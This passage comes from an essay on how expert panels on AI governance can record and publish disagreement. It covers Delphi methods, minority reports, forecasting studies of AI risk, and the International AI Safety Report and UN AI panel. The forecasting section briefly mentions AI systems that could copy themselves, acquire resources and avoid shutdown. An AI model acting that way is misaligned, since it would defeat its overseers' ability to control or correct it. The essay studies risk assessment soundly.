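Different panels can still reach different results. In a test published by Paul Shekelle and colleagues in 1998, several panels used the method on the same medical procedures and agreed only moderately about which operations were unnecessary, with a kappa of about 0.5. One panel's disagreements therefore don't show what another panel would have disputed.

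### Publishing the ratings and the failed items

The easiest way to show disagreement is to publish how many people chose each rating, with separate figures for groups such as company employees, academics and campaigners. If all the opponents of a statement work for AI companies, readers may suspect that the companies are protecting themselves. If the opponents come from every group, the objection probably has a broader basis.

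Publishing the ratings also lets other people test the organisers' choice of threshold, as Webbe and colleagues did with two medical projects. The main risk is to anonymity. If a panel has only two regulators and both give a statement the lowest rating, their colleagues will know how they voted. Organisers can combine small groups, but this hides some of the differences between them.

Publishing ratings does little about vagueness. All 15 panellists might give "appropriate testing" a 9, and the chart would show perfect harmony.

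A list of failed items needs less explanation than a set of charts. In *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, 20 British psychology experts considered 32 statements, 16 of which reached the 85% threshold. The researchers kept the other 16 as areas of divergence, so readers could see what the panel had considered but not endorsed. For the seven statements that went to a final round, panellists saw the percentage who had chosen each rating, as well as the average rating and other people's comments.

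However, "divergence" can be a misleading name for these items. If 13 of the 20 experts rated a statement as important and the other seven gave it the middle rating, it would have 65% support and count as divergence under the study's rules without a second vote, even though nobody had rated it as unimportant. The list would be more informative if it separated items that some experts opposed from items with lukewarm support.

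Speed and Metwally classify results by the experts' reasons as well as their ratings:

- Strong consensus requires at least 75% on one side and shared reasons.
- Operational consensus means 67% to 74% on one side, with only minor reservations among the rest.
- Conditional consensus means that ratings vary but the reasons point to common conditions.
- Divergence means that the reasons conflict.

Under this system, the result for statement A would depend on why five people opposed it. If they only wanted an exception that the supporters could accept, the panel would have conditional consensus. If they thought publication should always be voluntary, the panel would be divergent.

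The drawback is that much depends on the facilitator, who in Speed and Metwally's studies coded the written reasons and decided whether apparently opposed views were compatible. Readers would need to see those reasons to check the classification. The main panels also had only six senior experts, so four on one side meant operational consensus and five could mean strong consensus.

A list of failed items also leaves out proposals that the organisers discarded before the vote, such as the rarest suggestions in Barrios and colleagues' mental health studies. A complete record would list every proposal and show the stage at which any that failed were dropped.

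### Asking people to explain their opposition

Organisers of a policy Delphi look for the strongest opposing positions on a policy and the arguments for each, whereas those running an ordinary Delphi study treat disagreement as something that further rounds might reduce. Murray Turoff devised the policy Delphi around 1970 and described it in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book on Delphi studies.

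The organisers first define the issue and collect the options, including ones that participants add. Participants give their initial positions and explain their disagreements, then assess one another's reasons and reconsider the options. Turoff had them rate desirability and feasibility separately, as well as the importance of each issue and their confidence in the arguments. Readers can see from the separate ratings when experts want a law but doubt that governments will pass it. Stahl and colleagues lost this distinction when they averaged their experts' ratings.

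For statement A, the final document might set out three options: publish everything, publish everything except dangerous details, or report privately to a regulator. It would give the supporters' reasons and the opponents' replies for each. Researchers have used the policy Delphi in fields such as education, energy and security, but they have no agreed standard for running it. There seems to be no trial that randomly assigned groups to a policy Delphi or an ordinary one, so the case for using it on contested subjects rests mostly on its design.

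The method produces an analysis rather than a decision. That is a serious limitation for a conference that has promised to publish principles, though the conference could use the results to write them.

The American Foundation for the Blind used a milder version of this idea in a study of AI and disability. Participants saw the group's average rating for each statement that had not reached consensus in the second round. They could then move their own rating closer to the average or explain why they disagreed, and the researchers analysed the explanations as dissent.

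The American Foundation for the Blind's *Appendix C* lists 32 statements that reached consensus, in order of agreement. Some are specific or contentious. Participants agreed that employers should tell all applicants when they use AI to screen CVs, and that businesses are accountable for bias in the AI systems they deploy. A prediction that AI-driven prenatal screening will lead to eugenics appears near the bottom of the list. So the procedure asked for dissent and still produced more than platitudes, although the statements' specificity may have come from the people who drafted them.

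The procedure favours agreement because only dissenters have to write an explanation. A busy participant can avoid that work by moving their rating towards the group's. The average may also match nobody's view. With ten ratings of 8 and five of 2, participants would see a 6 and might think the group was mildly in favour. Organisers could correct both problems by showing the full distribution and asking everyone for a reason.

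### Alternative texts and minority reports

A group can also publish two versions of a disputed principle. One might require an independent laboratory to test powerful AI systems, and the other might let developers run the tests and report the results to a regulator. Supporters of each version can make it precise because they don't need the other side's approval. The group should say how many members support each version and whether anyone rejects both.

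Diplomats put rival phrases in square brackets in draft treaties, but they normally remove the brackets before adoption. If a group writing AI principles kept both versions of a disputed phrase, a company could choose the weaker one and still claim to follow the principles. This is a drawback when the principles are meant to be a common standard, but there is little evidence about how often it would happen.

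A minority report makes it clearer which text the group adopted. The majority publishes its recommendation, and members who reject it sign a statement giving their own view and reasons. The five dissenters on the 2014 US blood pressure panel did this, and the majority kept its exact target of 150.

Dissenters need permission, time and a place to publish. Organisers can provide all three by accepting dissents for publication until a set date after the final vote. Even so, people may be reluctant to criticise colleagues under their own names. An anonymous dissent would protect junior researchers, but readers could not check whether its authors had a financial interest.

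### Leaving expert judgments uncombined

When experts disagree about facts, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, organisers can ask each expert for a probability and publish the answers separately. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith did this with 16 climate scientists in *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, plotting each scientist's estimate of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The chart showed that one scientist expected far less warming than the rest, which an average would have hidden.

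The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to improve predictions, used a similar approach for AI risk in its 2022 tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on shorter-term predictions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not bring the groups much closer.

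To find out why, the institute then recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and forecasting. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Averaging the two final medians would give about 10%, which represents neither group's view.

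The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Most of the disagreement over risk by 2100 did not come from different predictions about the next few years.

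The groups were much closer on the chance of a severe bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. These outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or human wellbeing. So the main dispute was about when disaster might come and what form it might take. The sceptics started from the view that predictions of catastrophe this century needed much stronger evidence, while the worried group started from the view that creating something more capable than people was dangerous by default.

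Most members of both groups would probably have supported a principle such as "AI may pose serious long-term risks", and readers would have learned none of this from it. But the 22 participants were not a representative sample, so their medians don't show how many experts hold each view. The exercise was also slow and demanding, and forecasts can't settle what a government should do about a 1% risk.

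### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the report's original procedures, which cover disagreement in two places.

The writers have to say in the main text where scientists agree, and where and why they disagree. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations can also object to the draft. Bengio and the secretariat try to reach consensus with its members, but if they fail, Bengio decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

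A government's nominee therefore cannot hold up approval of a sentence as an IPCC delegate can, and has less reason to bargain for a vaguer one. The writers can keep the sentence and print the objection. The interim report of May 2024 had a short section for differing views, which named one objector, the Irish nominee Ciarán Seoighe, and gave his reason. He thought the report's tone was too negative and might suggest that humanity's prospects were bleak whatever governments did.

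The first full edition, published in January 2025, described disagreements over AI-enabled attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of human control. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. The 2026 edition describes similar disagreements. For instance, some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect lower wages and employment.

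These passages preserve positions that a consensus statement might have merged into "AI will have significant effects on work". But "some experts" could mean half of them or one in 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures do show the size of the gap, although they come from small groups. The writers could combine the two methods by surveying their contributors and printing the results beside the explanation.

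More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The independent experts had full discretion over the content. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy.

Policy neutrality makes agreement easier. Experts can explain that current tests miss some dangerous abilities without deciding whether to ban a model that has not passed them. A group writing principles has to make that kind of decision, so it could borrow this way of handling dissent but should expect more people to use it.

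### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets rules for choosing members, electing co-chairs and declaring conflicts of interest. It does not set an agreement threshold or a procedure for members to record dissent.

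The gap seems to have come partly from governments' need to agree. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed this. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recounts that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles for running the panel. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the June 2025 draft already had fewer details about the panel than earlier versions. The Assembly adopted the final resolution by consensus.

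Leaving out the rules helped the scientists, because governments did not give themselves a veto over the panel's findings. The United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. But the panel had to invent its own procedures while writing its first report.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could change a report's wording by a two-thirds vote and would approve the report by the same margin if consensus failed. The council could also add footnotes with dissenting opinions. The initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have working groups publish preliminary drafts of their more frequent reports, so outsiders could see what changed. Members of the European Union's scientific panel on AI adopt rules of procedure by simple majority,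 and those rules must cover voting, according to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025).

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write. Members formed seven working groups, and a smaller editorial group handled urgent decisions. Any member could attend the other groups' meetings and read their drafts. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, described this process to the General Assembly in June but did not mention a voting threshold (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

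At the same meeting, Ressa acknowledged that "consensus has a cost". She explained that when 40 scientists must agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She told governments to treat the coming report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

That description would fit if members had left out only the more alarming claims. But some members may have wanted a less alarming report and accepted stronger language than they liked, so for them the published text might be closer to a ceiling. Readers could tell which interpretation is right only if the panel published the claims it rejected and how many members supported each one.

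According to the disclaimer in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), the content represents a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can tell from this that members disagree, but not on which points. For example, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. All 40 members may accept that sentence, or ten may think it exaggerates the problem.

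Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel for playing down its disagreements. They want it to define consensus, explain how it handles minority positions and set out competing views with the evidence for each. They note that the panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement. The General Assembly's resolution asks only for assessments that synthesise and analyse research, so the panel seems to have set itself a more demanding standard.

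The panel did report some disagreements in the scientific literature. In notes in its reference list (e.g. reference 216), it contrasts one economist's estimate, that AI will raise a standard measure of productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, with a scenario in which output rises sharply while wages collapse. These contrasts are helpful, but few policymakers will read the notes. They also show only what researchers outside the panel think, and the panel's own members may divide differently.

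The UN scientific panel's definition of AI shows that a group can reuse agreed text and still change its meaning. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the wording to earlier OECD and EU definitions. The OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" in 2019 and changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives" in 2023. The UN panel's definition mentions no objectives. Salvaggio argues that such changes obscure the people who build AI. Some panel members may have raised the same objection, but the panel published no record of the discussion.

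The panel plans its first full annual report for 2027, so it has time to adopt better rules. It could start by letting members attach signed notes to particular findings.

### Objections to visible dissent

Publishing dissent can weaken a text's authority. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which even modest disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, 2020) found that telling people that experts disagreed usually had negative effects, while telling them about technical uncertainty, such as the range around an estimate, often did no harm.

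In *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*, Michael Salamone (2014) found that on prominent issues, a dissent could make people more willing to accept a US Supreme Court ruling they disliked, perhaps because they saw that someone had argued for their side. Dissents may have a similar effect on companies or campaigners who lose a vote on AI principles, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Organisers also can't count on keeping disagreement private. Thomas Metzinger told journalists about the red lines dropped from the EU's ethics guidelines, and climate scientists published the figures that governments had deleted from an IPCC summary. A planned minority report would at least let the majority reply in the same document. A group may lose some authority by publishing one, but it may not have deserved that authority if readers thought that everyone agreed.

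Participants might also dissent strategically. A company's employee could plausibly sign an objection to create doubt about a costly rule, or threaten to dissent publicly to get the rule softened. But people already make threats when a group wants unanimity, as two members of the EU's expert group reportedly did. A threat to dissent gives them less leverage if the group can adopt a text without everyone's support.

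The available records suggest people use formal dissent sparingly. NIH consensus panels rarely published minority opinions, and the interim International AI Safety Report recorded one objection from a panel of about 30. But NIH chose panellists without published positions, and the International AI Safety Report made no policy recommendations. A group writing rules for powerful companies would probably attract more dissent.

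Organisers can require dissenters to give reasons, propose different wording and declare their interests. According to Oweke, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. If only those four rejected a finding about corporate power, readers would want to know that they disagreed and where they worked.

Counting rules also need some protection against strategic rating. Suppose ten people strongly support statement A, one strongly opposes it and four have mild doubts. If those four rate it 3 instead of 5, they could make the panel appear split under the RAND/UCLA rule. Asking for written reasons would make this harder to hide, but a determined group could still invent them.

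The risk of giving fringe views too much weight has better experimental support. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler gave people the number of experts on each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. The comments made people see less agreement among the experts, even when they had been told that nearly all of the experts were on one side.

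Adding "38 members agreed and two disagreed" above two essays of equal length may not be enough to convey the imbalance. A group could give the two dissenters a paragraph and a link to their full argument. It could also show every member's rating on one chart, as Morgan and Keith did with their climate scientists, so that readers can see when only one member holds a view. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters before publishing a dissent would keep out more fringe opinions, but it would also exclude the occasional expert who notices a problem before everyone else. For that reason, it seems reasonable to let even a single dissenter publish a short signed note.

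### Comparing the designs

In the table, "E" marks an entry supported by a documented case, an experiment or the procedure's own rules, and "I" marks one inferred from how the design should work.

| Design | Omission | Vagueness | Status-quo wording | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratings by subgroup | Outsiders can recount items that failed (E) | Little help, since everyone may rate a vague item highly (I) | Little direct effect (I) | People in small groups may be identifiable (I) |
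| Failed items with reasons | Half the statements in one study stayed visible this way (E) | Less need to soften a sentence to save the topic (I) | Readers can see which new duties failed (I) | Longer documents, and early deletions may still be missing (E) |
| RAND/UCLA method | Separates a split from lukewarm support if the ratings are public (E) | Detailed cases leave less room for it (I) | New duties can pass despite many middling ratings (E) | Many separate cases to rate (E) |
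| Policy Delphi | Keeps opposed options in the document (E) | Encourages distinct options (I) | Keeps unfamiliar options under discussion (I) | Ends without a decision (E) |
| Written justification from dissenters | Preserves objections if the organisers publish them (I) | May reveal an exception that would satisfy both sides (I) | May favour whatever the group already prefers (I) | Dissenters do extra work (E) |
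| Alternative texts | Keeps both positions (I) | Lets each side write precisely (I) | A bolder text can appear beside the existing rule (I) | No single standard to follow (I) |
| Minority reports | Make the rejected position public (E) | The majority can keep exact wording (E) | Can defend an old rule or propose a new one (E) | May reduce public support, though results vary (E) |
| Uncombined expert judgments | Show the whole range of answers (E) | Exact questions produce exact answers (I) | Do not depend on previously agreed text (I) | Can take weeks and produce no principle (E) |
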